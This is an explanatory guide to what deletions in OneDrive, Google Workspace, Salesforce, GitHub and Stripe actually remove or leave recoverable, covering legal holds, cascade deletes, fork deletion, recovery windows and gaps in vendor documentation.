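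Microsoft's advice about OneDrive is inconsistent. Its guide to removing former employees says that the files remain accessible even after 30 days if the account still exists. *OneDrive retention and deletion* says that only deleting the account starts the clean-up, and that removing the licence does not. An agent that relied on either statement would think the files were safe indefinitely.

Microsoft's *What happens when your OneDrive account becomes unlicensed?* says that a OneDrive becomes read-only after 60 days without a licence. After 93 days, Microsoft archives it, and the user can no longer view or download anything. Administrators can't open the contents either, according to Microsoft's *Manage unlicensed OneDrive user accounts* as it stood in May 2026.

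Microsoft may also start deleting the OneDrive on day 93 if the company hasn't agreed to pay for its storage and no retention policy or legal hold covers it. The normal retention period and the 93 days in the recycle bin would still follow, so with default settings the files could be gone about seven months after someone removed the licence. Microsoft has more recently announced deletion after a year, but it is unclear whether this replaces the earlier process, so a company may not have the full year.

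Keeping the account makes recovery cheaper. If the user still exists, an administrator can assign a new licence, and the archived OneDrive comes back within 24 to 48 hours at no extra charge. If the user is gone, the company has to turn on billing for unlicensed accounts. Microsoft then charges $0.60 per gigabyte to reactivate the OneDrive, plus $0.05 per gigabyte each month for every OneDrive in the company that has been without a licence for more than 93 days. In Microsoft's example, a company with 100 of these accounts, each holding a terabyte, pays $614.40 to reactivate one of them and then $5,120 a month to store all 100.

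### What legal holds and retention rules protect

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve data that may matter in a lawsuit or investigation. Companies also set retention rules, which keep certain kinds of data for a fixed number of years. Google and Microsoft treat legal holds and retention rules differently, so an agent can't assume that a hold or rule makes a mistaken deletion harmless.

Google refuses to delete a user who has data on hold in Vault, its tool for preserving and searching company records. Google says that holds never expire and also block transfers of the user's data. Google's *Delete a user with data on hold* gives the steps for removing the block. An administrator should first ask the legal team whether the company must keep the data. If not, the administrator releases the account from every hold, waits 24 to 48 hours for the settings to update, and deletes the user.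 An agent that treated the refusal as an error and looked up a fix would find these instructions and could carry out every step except asking the legal team.

An administrator without Vault permissions can sometimes remove a user from a hold. A hold can apply to an organizational unit, a section of the company's user list such as the sales department. An administrator who can only manage users can take someone off that kind of hold by moving them to a different unit. This could easily happen by accident. If a company routinely moves departing employees to a "former employees" unit before deleting them, the move could release a salesperson from a hold on the sales department, and Google would no longer refuse the deletion.

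Google's retention rules give weaker protection. They don't stop an administrator from deleting a user, and they no longer apply to the user's data afterwards. Google warns in its guide that it can then purge data immediately and that restoring the user won't bring it back. This seems to conflict with the promise that restored users get their mail and files back, but the warning probably covers only data already marked for deletion, as an older version of Google's instructions on holds stated. Suppose an employee deleted an email in March and a seven-year retention rule preserved a copy. If an administrator deletes the employee's account in June and restores it the next day, the inbox comes back, but the March email may be permanently lost.

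The 20-day recovery window therefore doesn't cover everything, even if an administrator notices the mistake within minutes. Google's *Preserve data for users who leave your organization* advises companies that use Vault to give the account an Archived User licence instead of deleting it.

Microsoft lets an administrator delete a user whose data is on hold, but keeps the data. Exchange Online preserves the mailbox as an "inactive mailbox", and a hold on a OneDrive stops Microsoft from deleting it at the end of the retention period.

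The hold has to be in place before the OneDrive moves to the recycle bin, where it spends its last 93 days. Microsoft doesn't index that bin, so eDiscovery, its search tool for legal cases, can't find anything there to put on hold. In the timeline above, a lawyer who searched for the user's files on day 40 would find nothing, although an administrator could still restore them. eDiscovery also can't search a mailbox once its licence has been removed. A retention policy that deletes old content can also remove files before the 30 days are over.

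### The new limit on holds in OneDrive

Until mid-2026, Microsoft promised in its documentation that retention policies and legal holds would fully apply to an archived OneDrive. Under a five-year retention policy, for example, Microsoft would keep the files for five years even if the user had no licence.

Microsoft has made that protection depend on payment. Microsoft's *MC1381110* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced new rules from July 2026 for any OneDrive without a licence, including those of deleted users. Once a OneDrive has gone unpaid for a total of 12 months, Microsoft may delete it even if a retention policy or legal hold applies. Holds still protect files until July 2027, when the first will be at risk. A company can stop the process by assigning a licence or paying for the storage.

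The rules also weaken the ten-year option for deleted users. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Delete Unlicensed OneDrive for Business Accounts* (2026) quotes Microsoft's updated documentation, which lists "Retention settings" among the things that no longer prevent deletion. An administrator who chose 3,650 days would see that number in the settings, but Microsoft could delete the files after one unpaid year. Education and government customers are exempt.

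It is uncertain how strictly Microsoft will apply this. In June, Microsoft changed its wording from "permanently deleted" to "at risk of being deleted" (Jain, 2026, *Microsoft OneDrive Unlicensed Accounts Are Being Deleted*). The new wording might leave room for recovery, but Microsoft hasn't described any.

Investigators may lose access to the files before that. Smikar reports that eDiscovery stops finding an unlicensed OneDrive after 275 days, while Jain writes that Microsoft removes the data from the customer's environment on day 275. Microsoft's notice has no 275-day step and says the content stays available to eDiscovery until it is permanently deleted. The notice is the best evidence of the three, though Smikar wrote several weeks later and may have seen newer documentation. A legal team with an open case would be safer exporting the files before day 275.

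Microsoft 365 for IT Pros expressed little concern about the change, reasoning that abandoned accounts probably don't contain much that anyone would want back. That is plausible for most of them, but less so for accounts on legal hold, because somebody has already decided that those files might matter. Smikar reports that the record of the hold will remain after Microsoft deletes the files, so an agent that found a hold could conclude that the files were safe when they had already been deleted.

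Trying to delete the files doesn't reveal whether they are safe either. Under the rules as of May 2026, an administrator who tries to delete an archived OneDrive covered by a retention policy gets an error, but Microsoft may still delete the files after a year without payment. To find files at risk, an administrator can open the OneDrive accounts report in SharePoint's admin centre and select the detailed view, which gives the date each account lost its licence and the reason. The summary leaves out accounts that have been unlicensed for fewer than 93 days, when recovery is still easiest.

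## Which Salesforce records are deleted along with their parent?

Salesforce customers write many of the rules for what a deletion removes, whereas Google and Microsoft decide most of what disappears along with a deleted user. Companies use Salesforce to track their clients, and each entry is a record. An account describes a client company, a contact is a person who works there, an opportunity is a possible sale, and a case is a request for support. Salesforce calls each type of record an object. A company can add custom objects for anything else it wants to track, and its administrators decide how those records link to others.

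Deleting an account might therefore remove a few contacts for one Salesforce customer and years of safety records for another. Salesforce can document the types of link it offers, but not which ones each customer uses.

### Master-detail and lookup relationships

In a master-detail relationship, a detail record can't exist without its master. When someone deletes the master, Salesforce deletes all its detail records too, according to Salesforce's *Relationships Among Standard Objects and Fields*. For example, a company that maintains lifts might create a custom object for lifts and make each client's account the master of the records for the lifts in that client's buildings. Deleting the account would then delete those lift records.

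By default, nobody can move a detail record to a different master. An agent trying to save the lifts before deleting a duplicate account might first need an administrator to change that default.

In Salesforce, a custom object can't be the master of a standard one, so deleting a lift record can't delete an account through a master-detail relationship. Some standard objects, including leads, products and users, can't be masters of custom objects.

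A record can also have two masters. Suppose the company tracks product defects, and each defect can be linked to several support cases and vice versa. The company would create a "junction" record for each link, with the defect and the case as its masters. Deleting a case would delete its junction records but leave the defects, which would no longer show that this client had complained.

In a lookup relationship, which is looser, one record has a field that refers to another, and an administrator chooses what happens when someone deletes the record it refers to. Salesforce's *CustomField* lists three options, SetNull (the default), Restrict and Cascade, which work like the database rules of the same names.

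Cascade deletes the record that contains the lookup field, but Salesforce confusingly describes it as deleting "the lookup record and associated lookup fields". More misleadingly, Salesforce also states in its overview of relationships that a lookup has no effect on deletion. An agent that believed this would ignore every lookup, including those set to Cascade.

Packt's handbook for Salesforce administrators warns that Cascade bypasses security and sharing settings. An agent without permission to delete a record could therefore still delete it by deleting its parent, much as with Azure's resource groups.

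### Accounts, contacts, opportunities and cases

The labels on Salesforce's built-in relationships between standard objects can be misleading. Salesforce's *undelete()* states that deleting an account deletes all the contacts associated with it. But Salesforce's training site uses accounts and contacts as an example of a lookup relationship, and the default for lookups would be to keep the contacts and blank their account field.

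Salesforce's *Use a Custom Error Element and Flow to Prevent Record Deletion*, a blog post featuring the consultant Jeff Susich, warns that deleting an account also deletes its contacts, opportunities and cases. But it also says that Salesforce does not allow the deletion of an account with any cases or won opportunities. This probably means that contacts and open or lost opportunities are deleted with the account, while a case or a won opportunity normally blocks the deletion.

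The built-in block protects the accounts of existing customers better than those of potential ones. If a company hasn't bought anything yet, its account has no won opportunities and probably no cases, so Salesforce would let an agent delete the account even if a sales team had spent a year trying to win the company's business.

According to Salesforce's *delete()*, deleting a case also deletes its comments, history and links to solutions. If Salesforce can't delete one of the comments, it won't delete the case. This is safer than Azure's approach to resource groups, where an error can leave some of the contents deleted.

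### An example with 74 deleted records

Suppose someone asks an agent at the lift company to remove a client called Harbour Hotel. The account has no cases and no won opportunities, so Salesforce's built-in rules don't block the deletion. The company has set up lifts as details of the account and inspections as details of each lift.

| Records | Number | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Hotel's account | 1 | None | Deleted |
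| Contacts | 4 | Built-in link to the account | Deleted |
| Opportunities | 3 | Built-in link to the account | Deleted |
| Lifts | 6 | Master-detail, to the account | Deleted |
| Inspections, 10 per lift | 60 | Master-detail, to the lift | Deleted |
| Invoices | 5 | Lookup to the account, set to SetNull | Kept, with a blank account field |

The call deletes 74 records: the account, 13 children and 60 grandchildren. It also changes the five invoices, which brings the fan-out to 79. The agent needs only one line to do this. Without the server's address and login details, the example in Salesforce's *Delete a Record* is:

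`DELETE /services/data/v67.0/sobjects/Account/001D000000INjVe`

The documented reply to a delete request has no body. Salesforce's page for the endpoint, *Delete Records Using sObject Rows*, covers the request's parameters and headers but not child records.

Salesforce also has an API that uses SOAP, an older request format, and its page for the delete call does explain cascades. But the reply still doesn't list the records deleted along with the parent. According to Salesforce's *DeleteResult*, the reply contains one entry for each ID the caller sent, with the ID, whether the deletion succeeded and any errors. For Harbour Hotel, the agent would get one entry for 74 deleted records. A SOAP call can include up to 200 IDs, so an agent that deleted 200 similar accounts would remove 14,800 records and get 200 entries.

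After a deletion, an agent can find out more about what was removed. Salesforce's *Get a List of Deleted Records Within a Given Timeframe* describes a request that lists the records of one object that were deleted between two times. The agent would have to make separate requests for contacts, opportunities, lifts and inspections, so it would need to know already that inspections might have been deleted. Salesforce periodically purges the log behind this list, so the agent should check it soon after the deletion.

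### Safeguards that a cascade skips

Many companies add their own safeguards to Salesforce with triggers, custom code that runs when someone creates, changes or deletes a record. If the lift company had to keep inspection records for ten years, its programmer could write a trigger that blocks the deletion of any inspection record less than ten years old.

The trigger would work if an agent tried to delete a single inspection. If the agent deleted the account instead, the trigger wouldn't run, and all 60 inspections would be deleted without an error. Salesforce's *Operations That Don't Invoke Triggers* states: "Only records that initiate a delete cause trigger evaluation." Here, only the account initiates the deletion.

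A programmer who tested the trigger by deleting an inspection would see it work and could reasonably think the inspections were safe. An agent that read the trigger's code would probably think so too. The rule also affects triggers that do other jobs. For example, a trigger that copies each inspection to an archive before Salesforce deletes it would copy nothing during a cascade.

Putting the safeguard on the account avoids this problem. Susich did this with a flow, a Salesforce automation built without writing code. When someone tries to delete an account, the flow looks up its contacts and opportunities and shows an error if it finds either.

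Because Susich's flow checks only for contacts and opportunities, it would let someone at the lift company delete an account that had neither, even if it had six lifts and 60 inspections. Even a better flow on accounts wouldn't stop someone from deleting a single lift, which would also delete its ten inspections. To protect the inspections fully, the company needs separate safeguards on inspections, lifts and accounts.

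Susich built the flow because users needed permission to delete accounts in order to merge duplicates, and other accounts were disappearing too. An agent that cleans up duplicates would need the same permission. It should merge duplicates rather than delete them, because a merge moves the child records to the surviving account. But a merge is hard to undo, because restoring the duplicate from the Recycle Bin doesn't move its child records back.

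Two kinds of record are hard to protect with triggers, even when someone deletes them directly. A company that sells to individuals can store its customers as "person accounts". Deleting one runs account triggers but not contact triggers, so a safeguard written for contacts would miss these customers. Programmers also can't write delete triggers for ContentVersion, the object that stores versions of uploaded files.

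Restoring records can also skip custom code. Programmers can write triggers that run when someone restores a record, but Salesforce's *Triggers and Recovered Records* says they run only on the top-level object. Suppose the lift company forecasts sales in a separate program. A trigger on accounts removes all of a client's sales from the forecast when someone deletes the account, and a trigger on opportunities adds each sale back when someone restores the opportunity. If an administrator restored Harbour Hotel's account, its three opportunities would reappear in Salesforce, but the opportunity trigger wouldn't run, so the forecast would remain too low.

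### How much the Recycle Bin can restore

Deleted records normally stay in Salesforce's Recycle Bin for 15 days, according to Salesforce's *Deleting Records*. The backup vendor Flosum reports in *Salesforce Recycle Bin Retention* that Salesforce doesn't guarantee exactly when it purges them after that. A company can ask Salesforce support to extend the 15 days to 30.

Some deletions have no recovery window. Salesforce's Bulk API, designed for large jobs, has a "hard delete" option that bypasses the Recycle Bin. A user with enough permissions can also empty the bin early.

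Deleted records can be hard to find if an agent deleted them. Flosum explains that each user has a personal Recycle Bin for the items they deleted, and needs a broad permission called Modify All Data to see or restore items other people deleted. If an agent with its own Salesforce login deleted a salesperson's contacts, the salesperson wouldn't find them in their own bin and might think they were permanently deleted.

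Restoring a parent also restores the children that Salesforce deleted in the same cascade. If an administrator restored Harbour Hotel's account within the window, its contacts, opportunities, lifts and inspections would come back. The administrator couldn't restore just one inspection, because detail records from a cascade don't appear separately in the bin. A program can find that inspection by searching for deleted records, but gets an error if it tries to restore it.

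In a master-detail relationship, if someone deletes a detail record and later deletes its master, the detail record can no longer be recovered, even if the 15 days aren't over. Suppose an agent deletes one of a lift's ten inspections on Monday and the lift itself on Tuesday. Restoring the lift on Wednesday brings back the other nine inspections, but someone has to recreate the one deleted on Monday by hand.

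A careful agent can lose records here by emptying the account before deleting it, a step that is sensible on many systems and required by some services. If the agent deleted the 60 inspections, then the six lifts and finally the account, restoring the account would bring back only eight records: the account itself, four contacts and three opportunities. If it had deleted only the account, all 74 records would have been recoverable.

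The one advantage of deleting the records individually is that the triggers on lifts and inspections would run. An agent therefore has to choose between running the company's safeguards and keeping the records recoverable. It would do better to ask whether any triggers protect the records, and then delete only the account if nobody objects.

Child records can also be lost when a script tries to save them first. A script might try to move a client's tasks and meetings to another account and then delete the old one. If the move fails but the script continues, Salesforce deletes the tasks and meetings along with the old account. The company then has to restore the unwanted account to get them back. An agent should confirm that the records have moved before it deletes the old account.

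Salesforce says that restoring an account also restores all custom lookup relationships, except any that someone has replaced in the meantime. Harbour Hotel's five invoices would therefore point to the account again. If a colleague had filled in the blank field on two of them with a different account, those two would stay with that account.

Some objects can't be restored. Salesforce's example is AccountTeamMember, which records the colleagues who work on an account. In its documentation, Salesforce tells programmers to check that a record can be undeleted before they try to delete it.

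### Looking up the rules with the describe call

Most hosted services give customers no way to look up their deletion rules, but Salesforce does. An agent can send a "describe" request for any object, including the custom ones. For accounts, the request in Salesforce's *Get Field and Other Metadata for an Object* is:

`GET /services/data/v67.0/sobjects/Account/describe/`

The reply includes a list of child relationships. According to Salesforce's *DescribeSObjectResult*, each entry names the child object and the field that refers to the parent. It also has two true-or-false flags. `cascadeDelete` indicates whether deleting the parent deletes the child, and `restrictedDelete` indicates whether the child blocks the deletion. At the lift company, part of the entry for lifts would be:

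`"childSObject": "Lift__c", "cascadeDelete": true, "restrictedDelete": false`

The agent could then describe lifts, find that inspections cascade from them, and continue until it reached objects with no cascading children. This is much better evidence than a general help page because it covers the relationships this company has set up. The reply also has an `undeletable` flag, which is true if Salesforce allows that type of record to be restored.

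If both flags are false, the child record should survive, but the deletion may still change it. Both flags would be false in the entry for Harbour Hotel's invoices, although deleting the account clears a field in each invoice. An agent that looked only at records marked for cascade would find the 74 deletions but miss the five changes.

Salesforce has a second source for the same information, but its documentation is confusing. Salesforce's *RelationshipInfo* says that if `IsCascadeDelete` is true, the parent can't be deleted until all the child records are gone, which is the opposite of a cascade. The describe page is almost certainly right, because it fits the flag's name and Packt's explanation of the setting. An agent that relied on *RelationshipInfo* might try deleting the account, expecting Salesforce to refuse if the account had any lifts.

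The describe call covers types of record, not individual records, so it doesn't show how many lifts an account has. It also can't fully express a rule that depends on a record's contents. For example, a won opportunity blocks the deletion of its account and a lost one doesn't, but the flags are the same for every opportunity.

The agent has to search for the records to count them, and its count may be too low. A search returns only the records that the agent has permission to see, while a cascade through a lookup can also delete hidden ones. Searches also can't follow every relationship between parents and children, according to Salesforce's *Identifying Parent and Child Relationships*. An agent that counted 74 records should therefore report the total as at least 74.

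The count can also become outdated if a colleague adds records before the agent deletes the account. Salesforce offers partial protection. When an agent reads an account, the reply includes an ETag, a code that identifies the account's current version. The agent can include this code in its delete request, and Salesforce will then delete the account only if the code still matches. This protects against edits to the account itself, but adding an inspection to one of its lifts might not change the code.

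Custom automation is harder to check. The `triggerable` flag in the describe reply shows only whether an object supports triggers, not whether the company has written any. A trigger on accounts could delete the five invoices, which would otherwise have survived. ServiceNow, another platform for business records, has the same problem. An agent with access to the company's code and flows could look for such automation, but one with access only to the records would have to ask an administrator.

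The describe call also doesn't cover other software that uses Salesforce's data. If the lift company's scheduling program creates engineers' visits from the lift records, deleting Harbour Hotel's account could cancel next week's visits or leave them in the schedule with no address, depending on how the program works.

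## What happens to the forks when a GitHub repository is deleted?

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, deleting one repository can delete copies that belong to other people. A repository holds a project's files and their history as a series of commits, each recording one set of changes. It also holds much of the discussion about the code, including bug reports ("issues") and proposed changes ("pull requests"), and often a wiki with instructions.

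A fork is a repository that starts as a copy of another, which GitHub calls the upstream repository. A programmer can work on a fork without changing the original and then propose the changes to the upstream repository. According to GitHub's *Forks*, each fork can have its own issues, pull requests, wiki and branches (parallel versions of the code), so it may contain months of work that exists nowhere else on GitHub. The upstream repository, its forks and any forks of those forks make up a repository network.

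When someone deletes a private repository, GitHub also deletes its forks, including those in colleagues' personal accounts. If the repository is public, its public forks survive, and GitHub makes an active one, possibly owned by a stranger, the new upstream repository.

Large companies can also have internal repositories, which all members of the enterprise can read. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, deleting an internal repository deletes all its forks, as with a private one. In August 2026, GitHub described every fork of an internal repository as private, but its November documentation describes forks owned by organizations as internal. An agent that listed only the private forks before a deletion could miss the internal ones.

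Whether a fork survives also depends on the repository's past visibility. Suppose a company develops a tool in a private repository, an engineer, Mei, forks it, and the company then makes the repository public. GitHub keeps Mei's fork private and moves it into its own network. If the company later deletes the public repository, Mei's fork survives. An older GitHub page, *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*, states this explicitly.

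If someone makes a public repository private and later deletes it, its public forks should survive, because GitHub moves them into a separate network when the repository becomes private. An agent told to take some code offline could delete such a repository and wrongly conclude that no copies remained.

| Repository at the time of deletion | Effect on its forks |
|---|---|
| Private, and never public | GitHub deletes them |
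| Internal | GitHub deletes them |
| Public, and never private | They survive, and one becomes the new upstream repository |
| Public, but private earlier | Public forks survive, and so do private forks from the earlier period |
| Private, but public earlier | Public forks from the earlier period should survive; GitHub deletes private forks made since |

An agent can look for forks before deleting a repository. GitHub's *Understanding connections between repositories* describes a forks list and a graph of the whole network. The graph shows at most 100 recently updated branches and is available for private repositories only on paid plans. The owner of an upstream repository can read every fork in the network, so an agent with the owner's access could also check the forks for unmerged work.

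### Removing a person's access can delete their fork

When an administrator removes someone's access to a private repository, GitHub deletes that person's forks of it. Suppose a contractor has spent two weeks on a feature in a fork, and an agent removes the contractor's access on the last day of the contract, before anyone has merged the feature. The feature disappears from GitHub. Any copy on the contractor's computer survives, but the company would have to ask for it, and it wouldn't include the fork's issues or pull requests.

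The request to remove a collaborator contains no reference to a fork:

`DELETE /repos/OWNER/REPO/collaborators/USERNAME`

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for collaborators* is unusually informative and warns that removing a collaborator also deletes their fork, unassigns them from issues and cancels any outstanding invitations they sent. The API returns only "204 No Content", with no mention of the fork. Some permission changes continue in the background afterwards.

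The endpoint page doesn't limit this rule to private repositories, but *Forks* does. *Forks* is probably right, because people can fork a public repository without being collaborators on it. It is less clear whether a fork survives when its owner loses individual access but can still read the repository through their organization. GitHub mentions this case on the endpoint page but doesn't explain what happens to the fork.

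If an administrator deletes a team or removes its access to a private repository, GitHub also deletes the private forks of every member who has no access through another team. An agent asked to tidy up unused teams could therefore delete dozens of forks without sending any requests about a repository.

A version of GitHub's *Forks* for companies that run GitHub on their own servers describes an exception for forks in another organization, which survive when an individual loses access. Forks also survive if the company uses LDAP Sync, which copies user and team membership from the company's own directory. A company that removes someone's access to protect its code therefore can't assume that every copy is gone.

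People who lost access to a private repository in someone's personal account used to keep their forks, until GitHub announced in *Greater control over forks of your private repositories* that they would lose those too. An agent that learned the old rule from its training data would think that removing someone's access was harmless.

### What else disappears, and what GitHub can restore

GitHub's current deletion guide warns about forks and team permissions but doesn't list the rest of a repository's contents. An older version of GitHub's *Deleting a repository* also mentioned the wiki, issues and comments. The confirmation box on the website, as quoted in Linux Handbook's *Delete GitHub repository*, adds packages, secrets (stored passwords and keys), records of automated jobs and the repository's links to its collaborators. Linux Handbook also warns about release attachments, which are files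 a project offers for download, such as installers. A person who deletes a repository on the website may therefore see a fuller list than an agent that has read the guide and uses the API.

Pull requests are missing from these lists, but they belong to the repository just as issues do and are almost certainly deleted with it. Surviving forks don't preserve the original's issues or pull requests, because each fork has its own. A public project could lose ten years of bug reports even if hundreds of its forks remained online.

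The owner can restore some repositories within 90 days of deletion, according to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*. A deleted repository can take up to an hour to become available for restoration, so an agent that finds nothing right after the deletion shouldn't report a permanent loss. Restoring a repository doesn't restore its team permissions. In July 2025, GitHub also warned that release attachments and issue labels would be lost, but the 2026 guide mentions neither. GitHub may have fixed the problem or just shortened the page, so it is safer to download the release files before deleting the repository.

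Even within the 90-day window, an owner can't restore a deleted repository without help from GitHub Support if any other repository remains in its fork network. GitHub offers that help only to customers on paid plans. Public forks survive a deletion, so a single fork is enough to stop the owner of a public repository from restoring it alone.

A private repository should be easier to restore, because deleting it also deletes its forks and leaves the network empty. GitHub doesn't explain whether restoring it also restores the forks. The rule, read literally, could stop fork owners from restoring their forks, since the network would no longer be empty once the upstream repository was back.

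The same rule probably stops the contractor from restoring the deleted fork, because the company's repository still exists. But a removed member of an organization can have their private forks restored if the organization readmits them within three months, according to GitHub's *Removing a member from your organization*.

As on Google Cloud, permission to delete doesn't guarantee permission to restore. Anyone with admin rights on an organization's repository can delete it, unless a company policy prevents this, but only an owner of the organization can restore it.

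The rules are different when a company hosts GitHub itself. Site administrators can usually restore a repository within 90 days of its deletion, even if it had forks, but GitHub detaches the restored repository from its old fork network. An agent needs to know which version of GitHub it is using before it relies on either set of rules.

### Commits that outlast their repository

Deletion on GitHub can also remove less than the owner intended. Repositories in a fork network share their underlying data, so a commit made in one fork can remain accessible through another repository in the network after the fork is deleted. GitHub warns about this in its guide to forks.

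In *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, Joe Leon of the security company Truffle Security reported checking three popular public repositories from a large AI company and finding 40 working API keys, which programs use like passwords, in commits from deleted forks. In another case, a technology company had accidentally published a private key and then deleted the whole repository. Leon could still reach the key through a fork, even though the fork's owner had never copied that commit.

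Private work can leak in a similar way when a company publishes a project. Suppose a company keeps a private fork of a private repository for features that only paying customers will get. If it makes the original public, outsiders may be able to reach the commits made in the fork up to that point. Later commits stay private because the change of visibility splits the network in two.

GitHub designed repositories to work this way, but Truffle Security's chief executive, Dylan Ayrey, told IT Brew (*Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever*, 2024) that users are likely to think of a fork as a completely separate copy. Leon claims that the commits stay available for as long as one fork exists. GitHub says only that commits "can remain accessible", so an agent shouldn't count on recovering lost work from them.

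If a repository contained a leaked password, it is safer to assume that the commits survive its deletion. An agent that deleted the repository to remove the password could lose the project's issues and wiki and still leave the password exposed. Leon recommends replacing the leaked key, which makes any remaining copies useless.

### How HTTPie lost 54,000 stars

In 2022, the founder of HTTPie, an open-source tool for sending requests to web services, made its main repository private by mistake. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, GitHub then erased the repository's 54,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. It also erased the list of more than 1,000 watchers, who had asked for notifications about the project.

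HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars* explains how the mistake happened. The founder had just hidden a personal profile page by making the repository `jkbrzt/jkbrzt` private, and wanted to hide the HTTPie organization's empty profile page too. GitHub stores a person's profile page in a repository named after the person, but an organization's page in a repository called `.github`. The founder repeated the earlier steps from habit and made `httpie/cli`, the main project, private instead of `httpie/.github`.

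GitHub had displayed the warning "You will permanently lose all stars and watchers of this repository." The founder knew this rule but believed the selected repository was empty and had nothing to lose. The warning box looked the same for an empty repository as for one with 54,000 stars, so nothing in it showed the mistake.

The warning was a general one that described what the action does to any repository. A specific warning would have described the repository the founder had selected, for example by giving the number of stars it would lose. A general warning helps someone who doesn't know what the action does, but someone who knows this and has picked the wrong repository needs a specific one.

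Documentation also describes repositories only in general, so an agent can read all of it and still make HTTPie's mistake. Before hiding a repository it believes is empty, an agent should check that repository's files and star count. If it finds ten years of commits, it probably has the wrong name.

HTTPie recommended that confirmation boxes show exactly what the user is about to lose, and give no warning when nothing would be lost, so that people don't learn to ignore them. GitHub improved its box shortly after the post appeared. To delete a repository on the website, users have to type its name, much as they type the project ID in Google's console. This is a weaker check for an agent using a browser than for a person, because the agent could copy the name from the page without comparing it with its instructions.

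The founder noticed the error quickly but couldn't reverse it. GitHub blocked the repository from becoming public again for half an hour, while it finished deleting the stars. It then refused to restore them, citing side effects and cost, even though it had repaired the same mistake on its own GitHub Desktop project within hours. HTTPie, which had an obvious grievance, also reports that GitHub later restored a deleted repository for another project, T3, with all its forks and stars. GitHub can evidently recover data that its customers can't, but they can't rely on it to do so. Qovery's *We lost 3800 stars on Github in 1 click* describes an earlier loss like this one, where appeals to GitHub's support team also failed.

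GitHub still erases stars and watchers when a repository changes from public to private or from private to public, according to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*. In November 2025, GitHub described the stars as "permanently erased". The 2026 version omits "permanently" but doesn't offer any way to recover them.

On GitHub's free plan, making a repository private also takes down any site hosted from it through GitHub Pages. If the site has its own domain name, GitHub advises the owner to remove or update the domain's settings first, because someone else could otherwise take over the domain.

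## How much do vendors' own pages say about what a deletion removes?

Most vendors describe a deletion both on an endpoint page and in an administrator guide. An agent working through an API will normally look up the endpoint page, because it gives the exact form of the request. For four of the five calls compared below, the endpoint page gives less information than the guide about what the customer will lose.

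Google's endpoint page and guide differ the most, on deleting a Workspace user. The endpoint page describes the call only as "Deletes a user." It otherwise covers how to identify the user, the empty request body and the permission the caller needs. The guide, *Delete or remove a user from your organization*, lists about ten kinds of data that are deleted with the account.

For each call, the table below lists three effects and marks whether the vendor names each one on either page. A recovery window counts as an effect.

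| Container deleted | Effect | On the endpoint page | In the administrator guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace user | Mail and files deleted | No | Yes |
| Google Workspace user | Cloud projects can be orphaned | No | Yes |
| Google Workspace user | 20 days to restore | No | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 user | Mailbox removed | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 user | OneDrive files eventually deleted | No | Yes |
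| Microsoft 365 user | 30 days to restore | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud project | Resources inside deleted | No | Yes |
| Google Cloud project | Billing account disconnected | No | Yes |
| Google Cloud project | 30 days to restore | No | Yes |
| GitHub repository | Forks deleted, if private or internal | No | Yes |
| GitHub repository | Issues and wiki deleted | No | No |
| GitHub repository | 90 days to restore, in some cases | No | Yes |
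| Stripe customer | Active subscriptions cancelled | Yes | No |
| Stripe customer | Card details removed | Yes | No |
| Stripe customer | No way to undo it | Yes | No |

An agent that read only the endpoint pages would learn about 5 of these 15 effects. It would learn about 11 from the guides alone and 14 from both. This is a small, hand-picked sample, and a different choice of calls or effects would change the counts. Microsoft's results in the guide column are also generous, because its advice is spread over several help pages that an administrator would have to find.

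### What the endpoint pages cover

Endpoint pages explain how to make a request much better than they explain its effects. GitHub's reference for companies that host GitHub themselves describes more than 20 settings that a program can change when it updates a repository, including switches for the wiki and issues. On the same page, the entry for deleting a repository covers only who may do it, how to name the repository and which status codes the caller might get back. It lists "409 Conflict" without explaining what the conflict might be. An agent could learn from this entry whether it has permission to delete a repository, but not what else would be deleted with it.

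Documentation for other software can have the same omission. PSModule's *Remove-GitHubRepository* documents a PowerShell command for deleting a repository, and its description repeats GitHub's text about permissions almost word for word. Neither page mentions forks, and an agent that checked both would not have two independent sources, because both descriptions come from GitHub's text.

Google describes its user deletion call in one line, and adds that the caller can identify the user by their main email address, their ID or an alias, which is an extra address that delivers to the same mailbox. Suppose events@example.com is an alias for Omar's account, and someone asks an agent to remove it because the company no longer runs events. If the agent sent that address to the user deletion call, Google would delete Omar's whole account.

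According to Google Cloud's endpoint page for projects, a project stays in the list of projects until its deletion is complete, although nobody can update it. An agent that still finds the project there shouldn't conclude that the request failed. The page doesn't cover the quota, which limits how many projects a customer can have. Google Cloud explains in its guide that a project counts towards the quota until the 30 days are over, so an agent that deleted old projects to make room for new ones would take systems offline and gain no room for a month.

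Microsoft's endpoint page for deleting a user is more detailed. It covers the user's mailbox, licences and group memberships, and says that all of these come back if an administrator restores the user within 30 days. An earlier version, *Delete a user*, used only the vague term "user resources". The current page still leaves out OneDrive, where the user's files are.

### Stripe and Chargebee

The most informative of the five endpoint pages is *Delete a customer*, from the payments company Stripe. A "customer" in Stripe is the record of someone a business charges. In a few sentences, Stripe explains that deleting a customer is permanent, immediately cancels any active subscriptions, removes all credit card details and prevents new subscriptions.

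Suppose a gym bills its members through Stripe, and an agent finds two records for the same member and deletes one as a duplicate. If the agent picks the record with the subscription, Stripe stops charging the member at once, and the gym has to ask for the card details again. The agent could have learned this beforehand from the endpoint page. The reply it gets after the deletion contains only the customer's ID, the type of object and `"deleted": true`.

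Stripe's guide for people who use its website is less informative. *Customers* tells them to find the customer, tick the box next to the name and click Delete, and doesn't describe any effects. Stripe may show a warning when they click Delete, but someone who had read only the guide would know less beforehand than an agent that had read the API reference.

According to the guide, a customer can also have a credit balance and pending invoice items, which are charges waiting for the next invoice. Stripe doesn't explain on the endpoint page what happens to either. If the gym owed a member $60 in credit, the agent should ask about it before deleting the record.

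Stripe lets programs look up a deleted customer so that businesses can track the customer's history. An agent that looked up the ID to check its work would still find a record. Finding one doesn't mean the deletion failed or that anyone can reverse it.

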